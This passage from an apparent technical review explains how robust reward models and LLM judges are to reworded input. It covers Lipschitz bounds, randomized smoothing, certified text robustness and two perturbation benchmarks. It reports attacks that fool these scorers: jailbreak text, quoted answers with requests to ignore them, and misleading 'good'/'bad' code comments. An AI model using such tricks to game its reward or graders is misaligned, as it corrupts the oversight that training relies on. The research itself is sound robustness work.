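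A transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double the bound. A model with 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, contains 64 such additions, so its bound reaches 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the weights of the reward model's final layer have length 4, the bound guarantees that a margin of 2.0 is safe only against changes smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far below the rounding error of the computer that runs the model.

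### Attention has no global constant

In that calculation every block had a constant of 1, but standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention combines information across the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) by replacing each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. To compute the weights, the softmax function exponentiates dot products between vectors and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

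Kim and colleagues prove that this operation can change arbitrarily fast. In the simplest case each token is a single number x_i, and the weight it gives to token j is proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j), where a is a constant. If x_i is zero, all N weights are equal and the output is the plain mean. The derivative of the output with respect to x_i is then

a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N

where Var is the variance of the numbers. With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, 1 and −1, the derivative is 1. With 0, 10 and −10 it is 67, and with 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. The further apart the other tokens lie, the faster the weights shift towards one of them as x_i leaves zero. Since the variance has no ceiling, neither has the derivative.

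Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that does have a Lipschitz constant. It computes the attention weights from squared distances between vectors instead of dot products, and it applies the same matrix to both vectors being compared. Their bound on the constant grows as √N log N, where N is the number of tokens. Ordinary language models use dot products, but their attention also has a Lipschitz constant if the inputs are bounded. Normalization layers already bound them to some extent by keeping the lengths of the token vectors that enter an attention layer within a fixed range.

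Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, work out what follows from such a limit. If no token vector is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention operation on n tokens is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

Here A is the matrix that produces the dot products, V is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors, and the double bars stand for spectral norms. For fixed R, the bound grows like √n. If both norms are 1 and R is 15.5, roughly the average length of the token vectors in one of Castin and colleagues' experiments, the bound is about 8,300 for 100 tokens and 16,600 for 400. A transformer applies several such operations side by side in each layer, so their bounds add within a layer and then multiply across layers.

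Castin and colleagues construct inputs for which the constant does grow as √n, as long as n is not astronomically large, so the √n in the bound is not just the result of a loose proof. In these inputs, a large share of the tokens put nearly all their attention weight on one token. Moving that token by one unit moves each of their outputs by about one unit, so the length of the combined change is proportional to √n. By contrast, if all n tokens are identical and V leaves vectors unchanged, the local constant is 1 for any n.

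Real text lies in between. Castin and colleagues measured the local constant of single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4). If that rate held for longer texts, a 1,600-token response would have twice the constant of a 100-token response, instead of four times as under √n. In the pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also produced token vectors with larger norms after normalization. This exception matters because reward models start from pretrained models.

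These measurements add up the changes at all positions, but a reward model typically computes its score from the vector at the last position alone. Its final attention layer therefore cannot produce the factor of √n that comes from many outputs moving together, though all the layers below can. A bound made for scorers could use this fact.

### Training a transformer to have a small constant

If the bound for an ordinary transformer is too large to use, one can try to train a transformer whose bound stays small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, with language models of up to 145 million parameters. Instead of adding each block's output to its input, they took a weighted average of the two, giving the output a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of layers. A block with constant 1 then no longer doubles the bound. They also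 divided the dot products in attention by a larger number than usual and removed the normalization layers. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. They measured distance as the largest root-mean-square difference between the two vectors at any token position.

The 145-million-parameter models learned to predict the next token of internet text. The limit on the weight matrices was 1 for the first constrained model in the table, 8 for the second and 16 for the third.

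| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained, limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained, limit 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained, limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Getting a useful Lipschitz bound reduced accuracy by almost half. Another model matched the baseline's accuracy, but it needed four times as much training text, and its bound is too large to guarantee anything in practice. That bound probably overstates how sensitive the model is, though. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's internal values never exceeded 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's maximum. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case.

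The trade-off was less severe on small problems. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when an attacker altered the images, so a lower bound can accompany real robustness.

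Dividing any network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1, but does not change the size of the perturbation needed to flip a decision. A small constant therefore does not show robustness by itself, and the constants in the table can only be interpreted alongside the accuracies. The experiments do not show whether a reward model, which has only one output, would lose as much accuracy. The smoothness penalties that some developers add to reward-model training are milder but give no guarantee.

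### Measuring slopes directly

Other methods measure the sensitivity of the network as it is. For a reward model, the measurement that takes the least compute is the length of the gradient, because the score is a single number and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every token vector. Apart from rounding, this length is the local Lipschitz constant at that input. For any neighbourhood around the input, it is only a lower bound, because the slope may be greater nearby.

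Finite differences don't require gradients. One divides the difference between two inputs' scores by the distance between the inputs. This also works with an LLM judge if its provider reveals the probabilities of its answers. The result is again a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over any region that contains both inputs. Moving the inputs very close together doesn't help, because rounding errors like those Islam and colleagues observed can be larger than the difference in score.

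When a layer has many outputs, its local constant is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. An attention layer in BERT gives each token 768 entries, so the Jacobian for a passage of 100 tokens has 76,800 rows and columns, or almost 6 billion numbers. Castin and colleagues avoided building the full matrix by using power iteration. The method starts from a random direction, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The direction gradually turns towards the one that the layer stretches most. Stopping too soon gives an estimate below the true norm.

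Taking many measurements and keeping the largest gives a better estimate but not an upper bound, because the constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs and a sample contains only some of them. For example, suppose a score depends on one number between 0 and 1 and is flat except for a ramp of width 0.001, on which it rises by 1. Its constant is 1,000, but measuring the slope at 1,000 random points has a 37% chance of missing the ramp entirely and giving an estimate of zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, steep regions can occupy such a small share of the volume that no practical number of random points would be likely to hit them.

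### Extrapolating beyond the sample

One can try to infer the true maximum from the sampled ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced one such method, CLEVER, for image classifiers. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a guide to a software library, CLEVER draws random points around an input in several batches, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, which is the distribution extreme-value theory gives for maxima of quantities that have an upper limit. The fitted upper limit is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and dividing the margin by it gives an estimate of how large a perturbation the classifier withstands.

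If the batch maxima for a preference were 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6, the fitted limit might be 4, and a margin of 2.0 would give a CLEVER score of 2.0/4 = 0.5. A real application would use many more batches. The fitted limit can lie above or below the true constant, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the original experiments, CLEVER scores agreed well with the sizes of the perturbations that actual attacks needed.

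Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gives a counterexample. Rounding a fragile network's inputs to multiples of 1/255 barely changes how well it works and leaves it just as fragile, but turns its output into a step function. The gradient is then zero at almost every point, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A step function has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps, which give the function a Lipschitz constant. The ramps can be made so narrow that sampled points are arbitrarily unlikely to fall on them, and the user can't tell from CLEVER's output that the sample has missed them.

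*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends CLEVER by arguing that it uses the network's raw outputs, which avoids the flat ends of a final sigmoid, and that its random sampling is likely to reach points outside any small region where the gradient is uninformative. The paper treats rounded inputs separately. This defense covers ordinary networks that happen to have a few flat spots, but it doesn't rule out a function that is steep only where nobody sampled.

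The defence applies reasonably well to a reward model, because its score is a raw output with no sigmoid after it. When an LLM judge writes a whole-number grade, the grade is a step function. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere even though the grade jumps, so any gradient-based estimate has to use the probabilities of the judge's answers instead.

### Ratios measured on image reward functions

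Since a sample cannot determine the maximum, it makes sense to report the whole distribution of measured ratios. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, did this for four functions that score images by attractiveness or by how well they match a prompt. Their training method for image generators assumes that these scores change smoothly. The generator turns noise into a picture step by step, and at each step one can predict the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of predictions from the same run. For each pair they divided the change in score by the distance between the two pictures in the generator's compressed representation. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and computed 156,800 ratios per function, with these results in thousandths:

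| Reward function | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.206 | 0.711 | 0.981 | 2.536 |
| ImageReward | 0.111 | 0.588 | 0.940 | 2.461 |
| HPSv2 | 0.155 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 2.483 |
| PickScore | 0.191 | 0.609 | 0.870 | 1.809 |

The maxima range from 0.0018 to 0.0025, which is 9 to 22 times the medians and more than twice the 99th percentiles. Typical sensitivity is therefore far lower than the maximum, but the median alone would hide the rare steep cases. A sample this large also estimates the percentiles far more precisely than the maximum, which a single additional pair could raise.

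Zhang and colleagues call the maximum an empirical Lipschitz constant and conclude that smoothness is a universal property of such reward functions. The maximum is only a lower bound on the true constant. Each pair also came from successive versions of the same picture, and nobody searched for pairs with an unusually large ratio. Whether 0.0025 is small depends on how far apart typical pictures lie, since a score changing at that rate crosses its whole range over a distance of 400. Applying the figures to preferences would also require the score margins between competing pictures.

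No one seems to have published a comparable measurement for a text reward model. The main difficulty would be choosing a distance between texts, since the gradients and ratios would be easy enough to compute.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any knowledge of the network's internal structure. It replaces the scorer with a vote. One adds random noise to the input many times, lets the scorer choose between the two responses each time, and takes the more frequent winner. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the standard result for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the most frequent verdict has probability p_A and the next most frequent p_B, then the outcome of the vote stays the same for any change to the input shorter than

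r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With only two possible verdicts, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This again has the form of a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over the noise smooths any scorer, however erratic, to the point where Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. At a tie Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero, so it plays the part of the margin.

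Suppose σ is 0.5 and response A wins 97,700 of 100,000 noisy comparisons. If p_A were exactly 0.977, the radius would be 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The true probability could be slightly lower than the observed share, so the calculation uses a lower confidence limit, which is about 0.9755 at a 0.1% risk of error. The guaranteed radius is then 0.98. More noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also obscures the text, which pushes p_A towards one half.

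Smoothing requires many evaluations per input, and Voráček gives 100,000 as the usual number. For the 8,552 response pairs on which Xu and Kankanhalli tested reward models, that would mean 855 million noisy comparisons. Using fewer evaluations limits the radius. Even if A wins all 100 of 100 comparisons, the confidence limit is only 0.933 and the radius cannot exceed 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ after 100,000 straight wins. Voráček reduces the number of evaluations by checking the evidence as it comes in, so if ten evaluations make it clear that an input will not reach the desired radius, the other 99,990 can be skipped.

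The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original scorer, so a developer who certifies the smoothed version and then trains with the raw score has no guarantee for the score in use. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), methods based on Lipschitz bounds can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they support fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller radii.

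Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate does not amount to security. It guarantees only that every input within the radius receives the same verdict, which may be wrong. Their example is a useless classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. It has a certificate everywhere, with a radius of 0.34 if σ is 0.5. An input that an attacker has already manipulated can also have a certificate, and its radius then measures how far the input is from the correct answer. Publishing the radii may even help attackers by showing them where not to search.

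The guarantee holds if the original verdict was right and the attacker cannot leave the certified region. The second condition is realistic for someone who makes small edits to a given response, but not for a policy under training, which can write entirely new responses. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer could have large certified regions and still reward padding.

### Which distance between texts?

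All the radii so far are distances between vectors, but a text is a sequence of symbols. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the usual definition of the Lipschitz constant does not directly apply to text. The simplest solution is to measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a transformer looks up for each token before its first layer. But the lookup table is finite, so only some points in the embedding space correspond to text.

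Suppose every token's nearest neighbour in the table is at least 1.2 away. A preference that flips at distance 0.05 might still survive every possible replacement of a single token, because no other text lies that close. Likewise, the smoothing radius of 0.98 covers no other text of the same length. Texts of different lengths have no obvious distance between them in this space. The dot product of the gradient with the difference between two tokens' embeddings still estimates the effect of swapping one token for the other, but this linear approximation may be poor for a step as long as 1.2.

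Covering all possible edits with a region of embedding space also fails, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. A common verification method tracks a lower and an upper limit for every entry of every vector through the network. If an attacker may replace one character anywhere in the text, the limits at every position must allow for every character. Together, the limits include every sentence of the same length, and the network does not give all of those sentences the same label. Some researchers therefore allow only replacements from short lists of synonyms. Others apply the limits later in the network, which can take tens of thousands of evaluations for a single text.

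Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead define the Lipschitz constant in terms of Levenshtein (edit) distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They multiply the layer constants as before, but for the intermediate layers they use a related distance that also works for sequences of vectors. The embedding step's constant is the larger of the length of the longest character embedding and the largest distance between two character embeddings, because an edit may add a character, remove one or replace one with another. Dividing the margin by the total constant and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the label.

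This method needs only one evaluation per text, and on a dataset of news articles it ran about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. The trained classifier gave 38.80% of the articles a correct label that was guaranteed not to change under any single edit, and 13.93% a correct label guaranteed not to change under any two. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which are much simpler than a reward model, and training had held their Lipschitz constant at 1. Applying the method to a transformer would first require a Lipschitz constant for attention with respect to edit distance.

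Smoothing transfers to transformers more easily, with random edits in place of normally distributed noise. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves a guarantee for random deletion. Suppose the procedure deletes each token with probability 0.9, and the smoothed judge prefers A with probability 0.98. If someone replaces r tokens, the deletion removes all of them with probability 0.9^r, and the judge then receives the same text as it would have without the replacements. The probability of A can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r. For six replacements this is 0.47, which leaves at least 0.51, so A still wins, but the guarantee fails for seven. Replacements are the worst kind of edit for this method, so the result covers any mixture of six insertions, deletions and replacements. However, the judge receives only about a tenth of each text, which may be enough to recognize its topic but is hardly enough to find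 a factual error.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve more of the meaning by hiding a random selection of words and filling the gaps with similar ones. With two possible verdicts, the winner stays the same when d words are changed if its probability exceeds 0.5 + γΔ. Here Δ is the chance that at least one changed word stays visible, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how stable the refilling is. For a text of 20 words of which 4 stay visible, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. With γ = 1, the winner needs a probability above 0.70 to withstand one change and above 0.87 to withstand two, and no probability is high enough for three. With γ = 0.5, a probability of 0.76 is enough for three. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the justification for γ. This justification matters particularly if the procedure looks up synonyms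 of the hidden word itself, because an attacker's change to that word can then still affect the text.

Certified radii for large models are small. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) smoothed a safety detector based on GPT-4o by randomly replacing tokens. Like an LLM judge, the detector reads a text and returns a verdict, here whether a request is harmful. On a set of harmful requests, its average certified radius was 2.02 replaced tokens. That covers a couple of typos but not a paraphrase of a whole sentence.

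Even a large radius in edit distance would be only partly useful, because the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Suppose a reward model correctly lowers its score by 3 when someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", but wrongly lowers it by 1.5 when someone paraphrases the answer with 60 character edits. The score changes by 3 per edit in the first case and by 0.025 per edit in the second. Forcing the constant below 0.5 would rule out the correct reaction but still allow the error, since 60 edits could move the score by almost 30.

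A distance based on meaning would put the two cases in the right order, but measuring it usually requires another neural network, which makes mistakes and may itself be sensitive to wording. Also, if a paraphrase preserves meaning perfectly, its distance from the original is zero, so any change in score makes the ratio infinite. Only a reward model that ignored wording completely could have a finite Lipschitz constant. For meaning-preserving perturbations, it is more informative to skip the division by distance and record how much the margin changes, and how often the preference flips, over many rewordings of the same pair.

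## Experiments that reword the input of reward models

Two large studies rewrote the text that reward models read and recorded how the models' preferences changed. Wu and colleagues counted how often ten leading models still picked the better response after 28 kinds of change. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 models for a systematic loss of confidence in the right preference. Both studies found that most models are sensitive to these changes, but their results differ on which models and subjects are most sensitive.

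### Twenty-eight changes to one benchmark

Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard test with 2,985 items. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one of which should score higher, so a reward model that guesses at random is right 50% of the time.

Nine of the 28 changes use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of each text, appending a random web link, or encoding the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Ten more imitate the noise in real text. These include typing errors, paraphrases by the language model Llama-3-70B, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, and homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. The last nine apply to particular subjects. Four alter Python code, one alters maths solutions, and four add a jailbreak, a text meant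 to get a model to answer harmful requests.

The study measures how accurately reward models rank responses, since a harmless change of style may justify a lower score. This makes the test lenient, because both responses usually undergo the same change and any shared shift cancels out. Suppose response A scores 0.8, response B scores 0.7, and paraphrasing lowers every score by 0.2. Paraphrasing both leaves A ahead, but paraphrasing only A puts it behind B, and a policy under training can produce A in either wording. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes moved the raw scores a great deal but hardly affected accuracy. They therefore regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound on the effect of brittleness.

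The ten models come from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven give a numerical score, and three are language models trained to choose between two responses. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the changes, with the simple average over the ten models. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change | Average drop | Smallest | Largest |
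|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around every text | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| One word deleted from each text | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard | 5 | −6 | 17 |
| Answer formats swapped (maths only) | 11 | −1 | 23 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Winning response quoted above the prompt, with a request to ignore it | 17 | 3 | 43 |
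| Prompt in Rot-13 | 22 | 5 | 64 |
| Homoglyphs | 30 | 20 | 39 |
| Losing code appended to the winning code and vice versa | 48 | 17 | 78 |
| Comment "bad" on each line of winning code, "good" on losing code | 59 | 35 | 86 |

The best-known result comes from the maths items of RewardBench, where the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95.3% to 72.7%. This was the largest fall among the ten models tested, and one model gained 0.9 points. The Skywork model evidently used the box as a sign of a correct solution, but not as the only one, since its accuracy stayed well above 50%.

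A change that only added noise to the scores would push accuracy toward 50% but not below it, so accuracy below 50% points to a more specific fault. With the misleading comments in the code, eight of the ten models fell below 50%, so the word "good" affected their scores more than whether the program worked. Larger models were not generally more robust. One of the jailbreaks lowered a 70-billion-parameter evaluator's accuracy from 90.6% to 8.2%, so the evaluator nearly always preferred the harmful answer to the refusal.

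The drop in accuracy is a net figure, so it can be much smaller than the share of preferences that flipped. Under paraphrasing, the same Skywork model went from 90.5% to 75.0%, which means that at least about 16% of its preferences flipped, and as many as 35% if all its earlier mistakes became correct. A perturbation can also raise accuracy for no good reason, which counts as excellent robustness by the measure in the table. The accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 69.5% to 91.5% when every line of both programs carried the comment "bad", although the comments contain no information about which program works.

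The published version of the study adds GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Wu and colleagues prompted to choose between responses. Its accuracy dropped 7 points under paraphrasing and 9 with homoglyphs, far less than any of the ten reward models, but 54 when the losing code followed the winning code. Among the seven models that give a score, the one that ranked first on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

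### A penalty on the difference between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model of their own to be less sensitive. Their data consist of responses with human ratings s. Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each response y, and the model learned by minimising the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and in the main experiments its weight α is 10. If a response has a rating of 3, and the model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so the disagreement between the two wordings matters far more than the error in the score. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a standard model without the second term. RewardBench has four parts, and the two models had these accuracies on them:

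| Part of RewardBench | Original items, standard → penalised | Changed items, standard → penalised | Drop in points, standard → penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty roughly halves the drop on Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between the responses. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, where the penalised model is 4.2 points worse. On the changed items it is 3.6 points better. On Safety it is worse on both, and the drop is smaller only because accuracy fell more on the original items. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model does worse on Safety because the training data contained no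 safety items. They argue that accuracy on the changed items is the better measure of quality, since quirks of the benchmark may inflate a model's accuracy on the original ones. By that measure, the penalty helps on three of the benchmark's four parts.

Some of the benefit might come just from having more training text. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained a third model that treated the paraphrases as additional responses with the same ratings. Its drop on Chat Hard was 12.9 points, between those of the other two models, so the extra text accounts for part of the improvement.

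Oddly, on Chat Hard the penalty hardly reduced the drop under paraphrasing, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, but it reduced the drop under all other changes from 17.1 to 8.9. On Reasoning, the paraphrase drop rose slightly. The penalty therefore does something more general than teach the model to ignore paraphrases. Its effect was particularly strong when the winning response was quoted as text to be ignored. Without the penalty, this change reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With α = 20, the model scored 80.2% on the original items and 72.0% on the changed ones, even though its training data contained no changes of this type.

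Wu and colleagues tested whether the penalised model also leads to better responses. They used it and the standard model for best-of-n selection, with 64 responses to each prompt, and in another experiment fine-tuned a language model on the selected responses. Two LLM judges compared the results and preferred those from the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons.

This advantage is uncertain, partly because LLM judges tend to favour longer responses. When Wu and colleagues kept only pairs that differed by at most three tokens in length, Llama-3-70B still preferred the penalised model's responses in 58%, 57% and 52% of cases in the three settings, while Qwen2.5-72B preferred them in 50%, 54% and 47%. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons and has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points, so Qwen2.5-72B's results are indistinguishable from a tie. Llama-3-70B also wrote the paraphrases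 in the training data, so it is not a fully independent judge, and no humans rated the responses.

### Testing confidence instead of accuracy

A perturbation can weaken a preference without flipping it, so Zang and colleagues measure confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability σ(m) that a reward model assigns to the right preference. For each pair of responses, they compute confidence before (M) and after (M′) a perturbation and take the difference, ΔM = M − M′. A positive ΔM means the model's confidence in the right preference fell.

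Suppose a reward model gives these confidences for six pairs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is 100% both times, but average confidence falls from 0.825 to 0.725. The effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.10/0.077, or about 1.3. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of pairs gives the t statistic, about 3.2.

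To judge whether chance could explain this, the study uses a sign-flip permutation test. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, a rise in confidence would be as likely as a fall of the same size, so flipping the sign of any difference would produce equally plausible data. Six differences allow 64 combinations of signs. Only two give a t statistic at least as large as the observed one: the original signs, and the same signs with the fifth difference made positive. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.03. With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so the study draws B of them at random and calculates the p-value as (c + 1)/(B + 1), where c is the number of draws with a t statistic at least as large as the observed one. An ordinary t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues show that for most models they are not.

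The study tests each model on ten perturbations. Testing each at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent, so the study controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k smallest of the L p-values are all at most 0.05 · k/L, and reports those k effects. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.022, and all others exceed 0.05. The third is below 0.05 · 3/10 = 0.015, but the fourth is above 0.05 · 4/10 = 0.020, so the method reports three effects.

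Zang and colleagues modify this by dividing each threshold by an estimate of the probability that the perturbation has no effect. If those four p-values all come from changes to the response, and the estimate for such changes is one half, the threshold for k = 4 doubles to 0.040 and the fourth effect is also significant. Real effects tend to cluster in one group of perturbations, so the modified method finds more of them. The modification probably also explains why an effect size of 0.109 is significant for one model in the study while 0.192 is not for another.

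The effect size measures how consistently confidence falls, not how far. An effect size of 0.5 may mean an average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, or an average fall of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second would hardly ever matter. The framework lets users set a minimum effect size below which they tolerate a fall, but that minimum is in the same standardised units.

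### Synonyms and translation

Zang and colleagues applied this test to 26 models using RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, maths, code and safety items. Five perturbations change only the prompt and five change only the responses. On the chat items, the number of models with a significant loss of confidence was as follows.

| Perturbation | Changed text | Models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | prompt | 2 |
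| Spaces around punctuation | prompt | 3 |
| Typing errors | prompt | 11 |
| Random username appended | prompt | 12 |
| Random web link appended | prompt | 13 |
| Longer, more detailed version | responses | 4 |
| Markdown structure | responses | 9 |
| Translation plus Markdown structure | responses | 11 |
| Synonyms | responses | 20 |
| Translation | responses | 22 |

Synonyms and translation clearly do the most harm. Zang and colleagues infer that the models may rely on particular words more than on meaning.

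The paper also states that 21 of the 26 models fail under both kinds of perturbation, but in its results only 15 have at least one significant effect under each kind. Another seven are affected only by changes to the responses, and the remaining four show no significant effect.

The test is one-sided, so it does not detect gains in confidence. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in the right answer with Markdown structure (effect size −0.489) about as consistently as it lost confidence with synonyms (0.449). Both gains and losses matter to a user who wants scores that do not depend on formatting.

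Hardly any models lost confidence on maths and code, while most did on chat and safety. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust where criteria are objective and brittle where they are subjective. Another possible explanation is that a reward model that cannot tell correct code from incorrect code already has an average confidence of about one half, which rewording would not lower. The result also depends on the perturbations. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the standard model's largest drop was on Reasoning, which consists of maths and code, because that study swapped answer formats and added misleading comments. The benchmark matters too, since Zang and colleagues found more and larger effects on the chat items of RewardBench than on those of RM-Bench.

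Five models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. The middle column of the next table shows the average accuracy drop across the five kinds of typing error in reWordBench.

| Reward model | Accuracy drop, Wu and colleagues (points) | Effect size, Zang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 1.4 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 4.1 | 0.23 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 8.1 | 0.39 |
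| internlm2-20b-reward | 8.5 | 0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 16.4 | 0.17 (not significant) |

The first four models rank in roughly the same order in both studies. The last is the most fragile in one study and one of only four without any significant weakness in the other. The studies used different items, and Wu and colleagues put typing errors in the responses as well as the prompt. The way effect size is calculated may also explain part of the disagreement. If a model's scores lie so far apart that its confidence is always close to 0 or 1, and typing errors turn 18% of its preferences from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, its accuracy drops by 13 points. Its effect size is only 0.28, because the changes in confidence vary so much. A model whose confidence falls by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, has an effect size of 0.5 even if none of its preferences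 change.

### Does the audit predict the result of training?

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure is informative about the models that people train with these scores. They trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of ten reward models, five with low risk and five with high risk. They trained one copy normally and the other on prompts that contained typing errors and similar noise, with added instructions that led it to write responses with the stylistic changes from the audit. GPT-5 then compared the two copies on 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, format and language.

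The perturbed copy beat its normally trained counterpart less often when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation −0.881). The change in a reward model's accuracy under perturbation had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate (p = 0.467). Zang and colleagues conclude that their risk measure predicts training results much better than accuracy does.

The selection of reward models makes the first correlation look stronger than it is. If all five low-risk models did better than all five high-risk ones, but risk had nothing to do with performance within each group, the rank correlation would still average −0.76. The observed value is only a little more extreme, so the experiment supports a difference between the two groups but gives little evidence on whether finer differences in risk matter. Most of the 26 models lie between these two groups. Ten models are also too few to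 dismiss accuracy, because a measured correlation of −0.26 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4.

The comparison is also narrow. Each policy is compared only with the other policy trained on the same reward model, so a poor reward model that produces two equally poor policies does well. The perturbations during training were the same ones the audit had used to measure risk. The experiment shows that reward models that lose confidence under certain changes also produce worse policies when those changes are common in training, but it does not test whether these models are easier to exploit in ordinary training.

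### Did the right preference survive?

All these results assume that the better response is still better after the change. That is certainly true for some changes, such as adding a random web link after the question, which doesn't make a program written in response any worse. When another model makes the changes, the assumption has to be tested, and neither study had people judge the changed pairs again on a large scale.

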